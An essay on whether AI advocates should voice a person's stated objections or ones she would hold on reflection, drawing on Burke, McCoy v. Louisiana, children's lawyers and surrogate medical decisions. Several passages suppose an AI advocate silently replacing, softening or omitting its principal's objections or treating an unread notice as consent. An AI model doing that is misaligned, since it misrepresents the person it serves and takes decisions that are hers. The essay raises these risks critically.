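# Should an AI Advocate Voice What a Person Objects To Now, or What They Would Object To on Reflection?

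## What an AI advocate is and which objection it could voice

An AI advocate is an AI system that puts one person's case to a decision-maker, such as a health board, an employer, a court or another AI system. The person it represents is the principal. Lawyers and other human advocates have long done this work, and language models can now attempt parts of it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents interviewed people about AI safety priorities and then argued for them in a discussion over how to divide a budget. Most of the 746 participants would still rather have spoken for themselves.

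Much of an advocate's work is voicing a person's objections. A person may object because of a factual mistake, state a good reason badly, or hold a view she would give up after a week's thought. The advocate can voice the objection as she stated it, or the one it expects she would hold if she knew more and thought longer. Voicing the stated objection may give the decision-maker a weak case, while voicing the expected one may attribute to her something she does not believe.

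An AI advocate speaks to others on behalf of a person, its principal. An adviser speaks to the principal, who decides what to do with the advice. A mediator represents no one and looks for a statement that everyone involved can share, after taking in all their views. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users, and contrasts it with AI mediation by who has to be present. People in a mediated discussion must read, write and come back as it moves on. An advocate takes part while its principal is away, which saves her time but means she cannot interrupt when it misrepresents her.

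One system may be both a person's adviser and her advocate, which can remove the difficulty of choosing which objection to voice. If the system can reach her before it speaks on her behalf, it can tell her about her mistake and hear her response, so nobody has to guess her better-informed view. The choice becomes hard when she can't be reached, when constant questions would take more attention than she can spare, or when she hears the correction and rejects it.

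### Who controls the advocate

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) urged researchers and developers to build "agent advocates", which are AI agents that users control and that act only in those users' interests. They fear the alternative, platform agents, which would belong to the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media, or to newer companies that hope to displace them. They expect platform agents to win by default because these companies already have the users and the data, and because they have billions in AI investment to recover.

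Kapoor and colleagues begin by distinguishing kinds of intermediaries. An intermediary may represent one party, as a lawyer does, or go back and forth between parties, as a matchmaker does. It may serve its principal or itself. It may only pass messages along, or it may determine how the parties can interact. They argue that today's platforms go back and forth between parties, serve themselves and control how those parties interact. An agent built on that model would have as much information about its user as a close friend does, and the company behind it could use that information against her. An agent advocate would instead run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. To make that possible, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, common technical and safety standards, and market rules that stop platforms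 from blocking outside agents.

The more freely an AI advocate can depart from a person's words, the more that person depends on whoever controls the advocate. Suppose one company supplies both a patient's agent and the software her hospital runs on. The company could have the agent soften her complaints about the hospital. If the agent is supposed to repeat her words, she can catch the change by comparing its message with what she said. But she has nothing to compare the message with if the agent is supposed to report what she would say after long reflection.

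User control does not guarantee that an agent will be loyal. Kapoor and colleagues concede that making an agent loyal to its principal is "far from solved", and that a company may begin by serving users and later change direction. Even a perfectly loyal agent would have to decide which objection to voice, because the proposal is meant to protect both the user's interests and her autonomy, and these can conflict when she objects to something by mistake.

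### From the principal's words to her interests

A loyal AI system could aim at any of six things that Gabriel (2020) distinguished in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Following instructions alone is not enough. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists four faults that preferences can have: they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that the person has lowered them to match what they can get.

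A similar sequence applies to objections. In an invented example, a regional health board plans to close a village clinic. A resident tells her AI advocate that she objects because her mother would be an hour from care and because nobody consulted the village. She is right about the lack of consultation but wrong about the journey, which takes 25 minutes.

| Target | What the advocate may change | What the board would hear |
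|---|---|---|
| Stated objection | Nothing. This is what she says now that she objects to, with the reasons she gives. | "She objects to the closure because her mother would be an hour from care and because nobody asked the village." |
| Clarified objection | The wording, to bring out what she meant. | "She objects to the board closing the clinic before it has heard the village, and she fears that in an emergency her mother, an hour from care, would get help too late." |
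| Informed objection | Her factual mistakes, and nothing else. | "She objects to the closure because nobody asked the village, and her mother's 25-minute journey still counts against it, though less heavily." |
| Idealized objection | Whatever would change with full information, consistent reasoning and long reflection. | "She objects to any board closing a clinic without hearing the people who use it, and she would accept this closure if the board heard them and paid for home visits." |
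| Best interests | Anything. Someone else judges what is good for her, whether or not she would agree. | "The closure would be bad for her, because she would lose working hours driving her mother to appointments." |

The advocate can check a clarified objection by asking the person a single question, since she knows what she meant. The advocate keeps the hour in the sentence because she still believes it.

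An informed objection rests on two claims, one easier to verify than the other. The first is how long the journey takes, which an advocate can check on a map. The second is what she would think of the closure if she knew the true figure, which is less certain. Twenty-five minutes may still seem too long to her if her mother has a weak heart. Her complaint about consultation does not depend on the journey at all, so an advocate that withdrew her whole objection because one reason had failed would be doing more than correcting a factual error.

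Writers on AI often don't distinguish between the informed and the idealized versions. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), in a table of Gabriel's targets, describes the relevant one as what I would want "if I were rational and informed". The distinction is worth making for objections because correcting a journey time only takes a map, while correcting someone's reasoning requires a view of what good reasoning is, which that person may not share.

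The idealized sentence in the table is therefore only one guess. After long reflection, the resident might decide that a larger hospital would serve her mother better and drop the objection, or she might conclude that the village should run the clinic itself. Philosophical accounts of idealization try to specify the process of reflection, but no one can put her through it to see the result. An AI advocate that knows little about her may add further error by falling back on the model default, the position the model takes on a question when it represents nobody.

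Adaptive preferences nonetheless give a serious reason to look past what people say. Villagers who have put up with poor services for decades may not object to losing another. An advocate that voices only stated objections would then have nothing to tell the board on their behalf, while one that tries to voice idealized objections might have a lot to tell it, though none of the villagers would have said any of it.

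The other four targets all depend on the resident herself, as she is now or as she would be with better information or more time. Best interests, the fifth target, depends on somebody else's assessment, and she need never agree with it. In the table, her complaint about consultation has disappeared because the assessor did not think it affected her welfare. Another assessor, impressed by the larger hospital, could report that the closure would be good for her. Acting on such a report against her expressed will, for her own good, is paternalism.

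Each rewording also changes how the board sees the resident. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting for someone, a relation between two parties, from portraying someone as something, which adds a third term. An advocate that restates an objection does both. The clarified sentence portrays the resident as a frightened daughter, and the idealized one portrays her as a citizen with a principle about public bodies. She may accept the argument but dislike how it portrays her.

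### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have argued over a similar choice for more than two centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow their constituents' expressed preferences, from trustees, who follow their own understanding of the best action. A delegate would give the board the resident's stated objection, or at most a clarified one, while a trustee could give it any of the other versions.

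Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* of 3 November 1774. A colleague had argued for letting constituents bind their member of Parliament with instructions. Burke replied that a member should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always prefer their interest to his own, but that he owed them his judgment as well as his industry. He argued that government was a matter of reason, and that binding instructions fixed the conclusion before the discussion had begun. They also left the decision to people who might be three hundred miles from those who heard the arguments. Burke gave the speech after the voters had elected him, so they could no longer act on it at that election.

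Less of Burke's argument applies to an AI advocate than it may seem. Burke was describing a member of a body that decides for the whole nation, and he denied that Parliament was a place where each member acts "as an agent and advocate" for a local interest. An AI advocate before a health board has no vote and no duty to the region as a whole. It delivers an opinion to the board, which decides, and Burke called delivering an opinion "the right of all men". His point about distance still applies, because the resident formed her objection before she heard the board's case. If the board offers a free minibus during the meeting, somebody has to respond on her behalf.

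Burke's model of the trustee is also closer to best interests than to the idealized objection. Pitkin (1967) shows in *The Concept of Representation* that Burke thought of interests as objective and largely "unattached" to particular people. He spoke of the agricultural interest, for instance, rather than the interest of farmers. Birmingham elected no members, but in his view Bristol's members represented it because both cities shared in the trading interest. A trustee who represents interests like these does not need to ask what anyone would think on reflection.

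Pitkin thought that neither side could win the argument. Andeweg and Thomassen (2005), in *Modes of Political Representation*, quote her reasoning that a representative must really act, and so must have some independence, yet the represented must in some sense be acting through the representative, so there must be "no serious persistent conflict" between them. An advocate stops representing the resident at either extreme, whether it merely relays a message, answering the offer of a minibus by repeating its own first sentence, or reports at meeting after meeting that she would agree with the board if she thought about it.

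Pitkin's condition allows a single departure from the principal's words but not persistent ones, so a reviewer would have to look at many of an advocate's messages together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pitkin would judge representatives who make such a departure by the reasons they give for disobeying their constituents' preferences. It adds that she never adequately specified how to identify the objective interests that might justify disobedience. An AI advocate could meet this standard only if it told its principal that it had departed from her words, and why.

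Andeweg and Thomassen also separate controls that apply before a representative acts from those that apply afterwards. An AI advocate's principal can ratify what it proposes to say or what it has already said. If she ratifies a statement in advance, a guess about her informed objection becomes something she has endorsed. Advance approval protects her only if the advocate got it honestly, without manipulating her by hiding its aim or getting around her reasoning.

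Representatives and the people they represent seem to want different things from representation. Andeweg and Thomassen report Dutch surveys in which 33% of members of parliament in 2001 thought it more important to translate citizens' views into policy accurately than to seek support for their own party's views. In three surveys from 2002 and 2003, 76% to 85% of voters thought so. The question was about parties and elections, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would want from their own agent. Experiments that put language models in both roles bear on that more directly. Still, the surveys give some reason not to let those who build advocates decide alone how much discretion the advocates should have.

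### What an objection is for

Whether an advocate should voice a person's current objection or the one they would have on reflection may depend on the objection's purpose. An objection can inform the decision-maker, exercise a right to refuse, or put disagreement on record. People who debate whether representatives should be delegates or trustees assume that one answer fits every occasion, but Burke's own speech suggests that the purpose matters. He welcomed his constituents' opinions but rejected their binding instructions, and the same sentence can serve as an opinion or an instruction.

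If the board is still undecided, it can use the resident's objection as information, and the informed version is stronger than the one she stated. The board can look up the journey, and when it finds that the trip takes 25 minutes rather than the hour she claimed, it may discount her true complaint along with the false one. Her mistake is also worth reporting, because if she believes the journey takes an hour, the board has explained its plan poorly and her neighbours may believe the same thing.

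A right to refuse works differently. The resident has no veto over the closure, but suppose the board also wants to move her appointments to a video service and needs her consent. She refuses because she wrongly believes the service keeps recordings. Her refusal counts because it is hers, even if her reasons are poor. The advocate should report it as she stated it and tell her that the service keeps no recordings. If the advocate instead told the board that she would agree once she knew the facts, and the board went ahead, her right to refuse would have passed to the advocate. The problem is harder when someone cannot speak at all. Others may then have to decide as she would have, based on her known values, which lawyers call substituted judgment.

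Sometimes an objector expects to lose but wants the disagreement on record. An auditor, a court or the next board may later ask who objected to the closure, when, and on what grounds. They would need the resident's own words, including her mistaken figure of an hour, with the correct figure noted beside it. If the advocate had filed her idealized objection instead, the record would contain an opinion she did not hold at the time.

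One message to the board may have to serve more than one of these purposes. The advocate could send the resident's sentence, marked as hers, then the journey time, marked as a correction, and then any forecast of what she would think on reflection, marked as the advocate's own. This submission would be longer and clumsier, but if the advocate combined everything into one polished sentence, the board could not tell which part the resident said.

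## Lawyers whose clients reject their judgment

Lawyers often represent people who hear a correction and reject it. American legal ethics has rules for this, and courts have ruled on what should happen when a lawyer overrides a client to save the client's life.

### Objectives and means

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national professional body for lawyers, drafts model rules of conduct that states adopt in their own versions. Model Rule 1.2(a), which appears in the ABA's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and to consult the client about the means. The client decides whether to settle a civil case and, in a criminal case, whether to plead guilty, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. Lawyers can take other steps that the client has implicitly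 authorized, so they do not need permission for every question they ask a witness.

According to the comment on Massachusetts's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2*, the client has "the ultimate authority" over the purposes of the representation, within the limits of the law and the lawyer's professional obligations. According to the comment on Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2*, a lawyer need not use a particular means simply because the client wants it, but it is sometimes impossible to draw a clear line between objectives and means.

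An AI advocate would face the same difficulty. Suppose the resident who opposes the closure of her village clinic tells her advocate not to mention her mother's heart condition. The instruction may be a poor choice of means, since leaving the condition out weakens her argument, or it may be part of her objective, if she cares more about her mother's privacy than about winning. The advocate can't tell which without asking her. According to the ABA's comment on the rule, lawyers usually defer to clients about expense and harm to third parties, while clients usually defer to lawyers on technical and tactical matters.

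If a lawyer and client cannot agree, either may end the representation. This becomes harder as a trial approaches, because a judge may refuse to postpone the trial.

### A lawyer who conceded guilt

In 2008 Louisiana charged Robert McCoy with murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son, and prosecutors sought the death penalty. McCoy said that he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed the victims when a drug deal went wrong. The evidence against him was strong. For example, according to PBS's *Supreme Court says lawyer cannot override client's wish to maintain innocence*, investigators had linked cartridge casings at the scene to a gun from the vehicle he was riding in when police arrested him in Idaho.

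McCoy dismissed his public defender after the two fell out, and his parents hired another lawyer, Larry English. In a capital trial, the jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty and, if it convicts, then chooses the sentence. English saw no hope of an acquittal. He planned to admit that McCoy had killed the victims, argue that his mental state ruled out the specific intent needed for first-degree murder, and ask the jury to spare his life. McCoy objected and tried to replace him two days before the trial, but the judge refused, as the encyclopedia article *McCoy v. Louisiana* recounts.

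English told the jury in 2011 that McCoy had committed the three murders. McCoy then testified that he was innocent. The jury convicted him on all three counts. English asked for mercy because of McCoy's mental and emotional problems, but the jury returned three death verdicts.

Louisiana's courts upheld the convictions, but the Supreme Court held six to three in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) that English had violated McCoy's rights under the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees criminal defendants the assistance of counsel. Writing for the majority, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg relied on an earlier ruling that "an assistant, however expert, is still an assistant". Lawyers manage the trial, but a defendant who wants to maintain his innocence is choosing the objective of his defence, and his lawyer must abide by that choice. *Opinion analysis* (Howe, 2018) explains that this holds even when the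 lawyer's strategy might seem reasonable.

McCoy still refused after English had explained his plan, so what English told the jury was not McCoy's informed objection. English was acting on his own view of McCoy's best interests, which put avoiding execution first. The majority pointed out that a defendant may not share that priority. He may want above all to avoid the disgrace of admitting that he killed members of his family, or he may think life in prison not worth living and prefer to risk death for a small chance of exoneration. A defendant could hold either preference even after hearing a perfectly accurate forecast of the verdict.

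Louisiana's highest court had also reasoned that English could not maintain McCoy's innocence without helping him commit perjury. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because English, though he disbelieved McCoy's story, never doubted that McCoy believed it. The rules might have stopped English from presenting an alibi he knew to be perjured, but Louisiana could identify no rule that required him to admit his client's guilt. An AI advocate can likewise report the resident's mistaken journey time as her belief without vouching for it.

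### Why McCoy did not have to prove harm

A defendant who complains of a lawyer's mistakes must normally meet the test from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). He must show that the lawyer performed deficiently and that this caused prejudice, meaning a reasonable probability that the result would otherwise have been different. McCoy could hardly have shown prejudice, because the evidence was so strong that the jury would probably have convicted him whatever English said.

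The majority did not apply that test, because McCoy's complaint concerned his autonomy rather than English's competence. His right was violated as soon as the trial court let English take over a decision that belonged to McCoy. The majority classed this as a structural error, which entitles a defendant to a new trial without proof that the error affected the verdict. A court can ask whether a violation made a difference when the right exists to prevent wrongful convictions, but the right to choose one's own defence exists so that the defendant can decide how to protect his liberty.

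This reasoning matters for auditing AI advocates. An auditor who looked only at whether principals got good results could give high marks to an advocate that regularly replaced their objections with better ones. Requiring proof of harm would also leave people with weak cases unprotected, even though they are the people an advocate has most reason to overrule.

### The dissent and the retrial

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had changed the facts. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court rules for defendant in capital murder plea case*, he argued that English had never really admitted McCoy's guilt. English had conceded that McCoy killed the victims, which is one element of first-degree murder, but had contested another element, McCoy's intent.

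Alito also worried that the majority's rule, which covers a client who wants to maintain "innocence of the charged criminal acts", left some cases unclear. For example, it is a crime for a convicted felon to possess a gun, and a prosecutor can usually prove the earlier conviction with a court record. Alito thought it was unclear whether a lawyer must waste the jury's patience by disputing that conviction if the client insists on denying it.

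The dissent's most useful point for AI advocates is about silence. As the Federalist Society summarizes it, Alito thought it arbitrary to forbid a lawyer from conceding an element while letting the lawyer conspicuously leave it out of the argument. The jury may draw the same conclusion from either. Silence still makes some difference to a defendant in McCoy's position, because he can testify without his lawyer contradicting him. But an AI advocate's principal is usually absent, so if the advocate omits her complaint about consultation because it thinks the complaint is weak, nobody else present will raise it. Omission may therefore be a more serious fault in an AI advocate than in a lawyer.

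The ruling gave McCoy a new trial, and prosecutors planned to try him for first-degree murder again. His new lawyers told the judge that he did not understand his situation and could not help prepare his defence. According to the encyclopedia article *McCoy v. Louisiana*, in July 2024 the judge agreed with a panel of three doctors that McCoy lacked the mental capacity to defend himself and ordered him to a forensic hospital for treatment.

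That finding came 13 years after the first trial and does not show that McCoy lacked capacity in 2011. Still, it complicates the case as a model for respecting stated objections, because a client's right to set the objective depends on being able to set one. McCoy's new lawyers put their doubts to a judge, who appointed doctors to examine him. A principal gets no such hearing if her advocate quietly discounts what she says because it assumes she cannot mean it.

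Other prisoners have invoked the ruling. The Louisiana Supreme Court sent one case back to a trial court because of it, according to FindLaw's *State of Louisiana v. James Claiborne Magee*. In Texas, Billie Coble relied on it in a final petition challenging his murder conviction, the Texas Tribune reported. The state executed him in February 2019.

### A client who would not answer

The Supreme Court had reached a different result in 2004, in *Florida v. Nixon* (text at FindLaw). Joe Elton Nixon had confessed in detail to kidnapping and killing a woman in 1984, and physical evidence and witnesses supported his confession. His public defender, Michael Corin, questioned the state's potential witnesses before trial and decided that nobody could reasonably dispute Nixon's guilt. He offered guilty pleas in return for a life sentence, but the prosecutors refused.

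Corin then chose much the same strategy that English later used. He feared that if he denied the killing in the first phase, the jury would not believe his argument in the second that mental illness explained it. He tried to explain the strategy to Nixon at least three times. Nixon neither approved nor protested, and gave Corin almost no help in preparing the case. Corin later said that lawyers often have to make decisions "because the client does nothing".

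During jury selection Nixon took off his clothes, refused to enter the courtroom and threatened to make the guards shoot him. The judge questioned him in a holding cell and ruled that he had given up his right to attend. Corin conceded guilt in Nixon's absence, then called eight witnesses to try to save him from a death sentence. The jury recommended death, though the trial judge praised Corin's tactics.

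Florida's highest court ordered a new trial because Nixon had never given "affirmative, explicit acceptance" of the concession, which it considered equivalent to a guilty plea. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, with Chief Justice William Rehnquist not taking part. Ginsburg, who wrote this opinion too, explained that Nixon had kept rights that a guilty plea would have taken away. The state still had to prove its case with admissible evidence, Corin could challenge that evidence, and Nixon could appeal over errors at trial. Corin had fulfilled his duty to consult his client about important decisions. When Nixon didn't respond, Corin could use his own judgment, and a court would assess his performance under the ordinary *Strickland* test.

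In 2018 the majority distinguished the cases by what each client had done. Nixon complained about the concession only after the trial, while McCoy had opposed it at every opportunity, both privately and in open court. An advocate therefore has more discretion when a principal stays silent than when she objects. The rule is practical, because otherwise an unresponsive client could prevent any defence at all, but it gives less protection to a timid client who dislikes the plan and says nothing than to a confident one with the same opinion.

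Nixon's silence was not ratification in any ordinary sense. A Florida trial judge did find that he had consented "through his behavior", but the Supreme Court held that Corin had not needed his express consent. Software could easily blur the distinction between silence and approval. An AI advocate might send its principal a notice of what it plans to say, receive no answer and record that she approved. Corin had repeatedly explained his plan to Nixon, whom he had represented before, and two court hearings later examined what he had told him. An unread notification is much weaker evidence that the principal was consulted.

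### Three ways to represent a child

Adults who disagree with their lawyers are usually presumed competent, so it is easier to justify following their stated wishes than a child's. When a state agency accuses parents of abuse or neglect, a judge may have to decide whether their child should live at home, with a relative or in foster care. The federal Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act, first passed in 1974, makes some funding conditional on giving each child in these cases a guardian ad litem, a person who investigates and tells the court what would be best for the child. The guardian may be a lawyer or a trained volunteer. States differ on whether the child also gets a lawyer, and on whether that lawyer follows the child's instructions.

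In an invented case, a nine-year-old girl in foster care wants to go home. She believes her mother has stopped drinking, but her mother has relapsed. A lawyer who represents her stated wishes would argue for her return and look for evidence to support it and arrangements that might make it safe, such as daily visits from an aunt. A lawyer who represents her best interests could argue that she should stay in foster care, whatever she thinks.

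Under substituted judgment, the lawyer would ask what this girl would decide if she could consider the question adequately. If she is most attached to her younger brother, the lawyer might ask the judge to place them together near their mother. That position resembles an informed objection, though working it out may take more than correcting her facts, because her age may also limit how well she can weigh them.

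A lawyer who represents a child's stated wishes should still explain the choices and their likely consequences, including the chance that the judge will refuse the child's request, rather than just repeat the first thing she says. After hearing about the relapse, the girl might decide to ask for longer visits instead. The lawyer could truthfully present that request as hers, because she would have changed her own mind. But a nine-year-old may agree with an adult simply because the adult seems to want it, and a lawyer who describes only the frightening consequences of going home can manipulate her into the position the lawyer already preferred.

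### What the ABA asks of children's lawyers

In 2011 the ABA adopted its *Model Act Governing the Representation of Children in Abuse, Neglect, and Dependency Proceedings*, which applies only in states that enact it. Under the Act, a court must appoint a lawyer for every child who is the subject of an abuse or neglect petition. The lawyer owes the child the same loyalty, confidentiality and competence owed to an adult client, and normally follows the child's directions. The court may also appoint a best interests advocate, who does not act as the child's lawyer.

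If a child cannot direct the lawyer on some question, the Act calls for substituted judgment rather than the lawyer's view of her best interests. This works better for a teenager in a coma than for a baby, who has no known values from which to infer what she would decide. A lawyer deciding what a baby would want may have little to go on except a view of what is good for babies.

Under Model Rule 1.14, a lawyer must maintain a normal relationship, as far as reasonably possible, with a client of any age whose capacity is diminished. The lawyer may take protective action only if the client also faces a risk of substantial harm and cannot adequately protect herself. This can include consulting people who can help or, in appropriate cases, asking a court to appoint a guardian. The lawyer may reveal confidential information only as far as the protection requires. According to the ABA's comment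 on the rule, even children of five or six can have opinions that deserve weight in custody proceedings.

The same comment lists factors for judging a client's capacity, including whether she can explain her reasoning, whether she appreciates the consequences, and whether her decision fits her long-term commitments and values. It also lists the "substantive fairness" of the decision, which invites circular reasoning. A lawyer who thinks a client's choice is bad can treat that as evidence that the client lacks capacity, and then use the lack of capacity as a reason to resist the choice. Someone designing an AI advocate would face the same temptation. It would be safer to test whether the principal understands the decision before considering whether she has decided well.

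### Separating the child's voice from her welfare

Those who think a child's lawyer should argue for her stated wishes say the lawyer doesn't need to weigh her welfare because other people in court already do. The judge must decide what is best for her, and the agency's lawyer will explain the dangers at home. If the child's lawyer also gives an opinion about her welfare, the judge may hear the same opinion twice and never hear the child's own case. Lawyers also have little training in child development, so two of them might make opposite recommendations for the same girl, depending on their own ideas about family life.

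The objection is that an immature or mistaken child may be harmed if her lawyer obeys her. She may ask to go home out of loyalty or fear, or because a parent has coached her. Supporters can answer that the judge does not have to obey the child, so a forceful argument for returning home leads to harm only if the judge accepts it. That answer depends on the other people in the courtroom doing their jobs. If an overworked agency presents a weak case while skilled lawyers for mother and daughter both argue for reunion, the judge may send the girl back to danger.

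Confidentiality makes the problem worse. The girl might tell her lawyer about violence that the agency has missed and ask the lawyer to keep it secret. ABA rules allow a lawyer to disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, but much of what should worry a judge is less certain or less severe. The case for arguing only for what the client wants is therefore weakest when the advocate alone knows the fact that would change the decision.

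One response is to give the two jobs to different people. A lawyer presents the girl's wishes, and a separate guardian ad litem investigates and recommends what would be best for her. The ABA's 1996 *Standards of Practice for Lawyers Who Represent Children in Abuse and Neglect Cases* allowed a lawyer to request a guardian when a child's wishes would seriously harm the child, and to continue arguing for those wishes. The lawyer could not reveal any reason for the request that would compromise the child's position.

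A judge can still guess why a lawyer has asked for a guardian. Appointing one in every case would prevent this but cost more. A judge may also trust the guardian's apparently neutral report so much that the lawyer's argument makes no difference. Even so, splitting the roles is better than having one person tell the court what the girl wants and then argue against it. She can speak frankly to her lawyer, and the judge knows whether each statement comes from her or from an adult's assessment of her.

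Research on outcomes does little to settle whether lawyers serve children better by following their stated wishes or by pursuing their best interests. Zinn and Slowriver's *Expediting Permanency* (2008) compared children who had lawyers from a legal aid project in Palm Beach County, Florida, with similar children who did not, and found that those with the lawyers reached permanent homes faster. A later randomized experiment by Orlebeke and colleagues (2016), in Georgia and Washington State, tested a training programme for children's lawyers rather than comparing the two approaches, and its results were mostly modest. How quickly a child reaches a permanent home is also a poor measure of whether anyone heard her objection to it.

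### From lawyers to AI advocates

The cases offer two separate reasons for an AI advocate to voice a stated objection. The reason in McCoy's case is his right to decide, which would apply even if nobody else were looking after his welfare. The argument for children depends on having a judge who looks after the child's welfare. A health board has a duty to consider patients' welfare and has clinicians to advise it, so the resident's advocate can leave that judgment to the board. When she is dealing with a landlord or a debt collector, her advocate cannot assume that anyone is considering her welfare. It then has more reason to warn her privately that her objection is mistaken, though she still has the right to decide.

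The division between objectives and means carries over fairly well to AI advocates. The resident should choose whether to oppose the closure outright or only the lack of consultation, and her advocate can choose which argument to put first. If it wants to drop one of her reasons, it should ask her, because being heard on that point may be one of her objectives.

The analogy is weaker on accountability. Lawyers must qualify for a licence, which they can lose, and a client can complain to a disciplinary body or sue for malpractice. An AI system has no career to protect, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built it or the organization that deployed it. Their incentives then depend on whether they face consequences when the system misrepresents someone. A lawyer who habitually overrules clients also affects only their own clients, whereas a tendency in a widely used model could alter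 the objections of thousands of people in the same direction.

Being in the courtroom gave McCoy another advantage over most people represented by AI advocates. He heard English concede his guilt, protested, and testified that he was innocent. A transcript recorded what both men said, so the Supreme Court could order a new trial seven years later. The resident, by contrast, may never learn what her advocate told the board. She would need at least a copy of its statement in time to correct it, and a way to make the board reconsider if her correction came too late.

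## Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Unlike McCoy, who could contradict his lawyer in open court, a patient in a coma cannot contradict anyone, and nobody can tell her about a mistake and hear her response. Someone else has to tell the doctors what she would want, and she may never find out what that person said. Medicine has a standard for this task and decades of research on how well people perform it. More recently, researchers have proposed having AI do part of it.

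### The patient's own choice

When a patient loses the capacity to decide and has not named anyone to decide for her, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that the surrogate must use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. A daughter deciding about dialysis for her comatose father should ask what he would have chosen for his present condition, even if she would choose differently for herself or thinks his choice would be a mistake.

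The substituted judgment standard lets the daughter imagine her father better informed, but not wiser. He may never have thought about dialysis, so she has to imagine him knowing his diagnosis and prospects, which makes her answer resemble an informed objection. But if he distrusted hospitals all his life and would have refused dialysis for that reason, the correct substituted judgment is a refusal. She can leave it to philosophers of idealization to decide whether a more reflective version of him would have authority over the man he was.

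Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, justify the standard in the usual way, as respect for the autonomy the patient used to have. They add that it matters most when no treatment is clearly best. If one option offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one, a doctor can't choose between them on medical grounds alone and needs to know how the patient would weigh them.

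In practice, many surrogates consider more than what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mainly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should respect their partners' wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

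### How well relatives predict

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of how accurately surrogates predict patients' wishes. It covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers had asked patients what they would want in hypothetical situations, such as whether doctors should try to revive them after a stroke had left them in a coma, and had separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those chosen by patients were no more accurate than relatives assigned by law, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not.

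*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a similar median accuracy of 71% across studies that included dementia or other cognitive impairment, with half the results between 64% and 75%. The studies it reviewed had mixed results on whether talking helps. In one from 1998, surrogates whose relatives had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly. In a much larger one from 2008, with 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less uncertain but no less likely to be wrong. *I Wish I Knew* reaches the same conclusion about couples. Discussing care may therefore make people more confident when they speak for each other without making them more accurate.

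Some errors seem to arise because surrogates picture the illness differently from the patient. Clayton and colleagues include a study of only 14 pairs in which every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard a verbal description. Other errors arise because surrogates project their own preferences onto the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. Participants expected their partners to choose much as they would themselves.

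Surrogates can also agree with patients most of the time without knowing what each individual wants. A study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a clot-dissolving drug, and the surrogates predicted the patients' answers 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so saying yes for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. The researchers also calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and is zero when there is none. It ranged from -0.02 to 0.18 across four scenarios. An advocate can be right about nearly everyone by reporting what most people want, but the patients it gets wrong will be the dissenters, who need an advocate most.

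Shalowitz and colleagues tested such an advocate in 2007. Their rule, based on opinion research among Americans in general, predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. It used no information about the patient except the medical situation. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both scores were higher than in the earlier review, probably because these scenarios were easier.

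All these figures come from people who could still speak and who answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. Nobody can check a prediction against what an unconscious patient wants. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real emergencies, when they are grieving and have complicated medical facts to absorb.

### A language model tuned on one patient

If a crude rule could predict patients' choices as well as relatives do, a more refined one might do better. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor that would infer a patient's choice from the choices of people similar in age, sex, religion and other characteristics. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient as an individual, because it would not be based on her own values.

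Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. An engineer would fine-tune an existing language model, training it further on text from the patient so that its output follows the patterns in that text. The text might include emails, blog posts, health records, interviews and questionnaires. A doctor or relative could then ask the model what the patient would have chosen. They intend the P4 to inform surrogates and doctors, who would still decide. It could matter most for patients with no relative or friend to speak for them.

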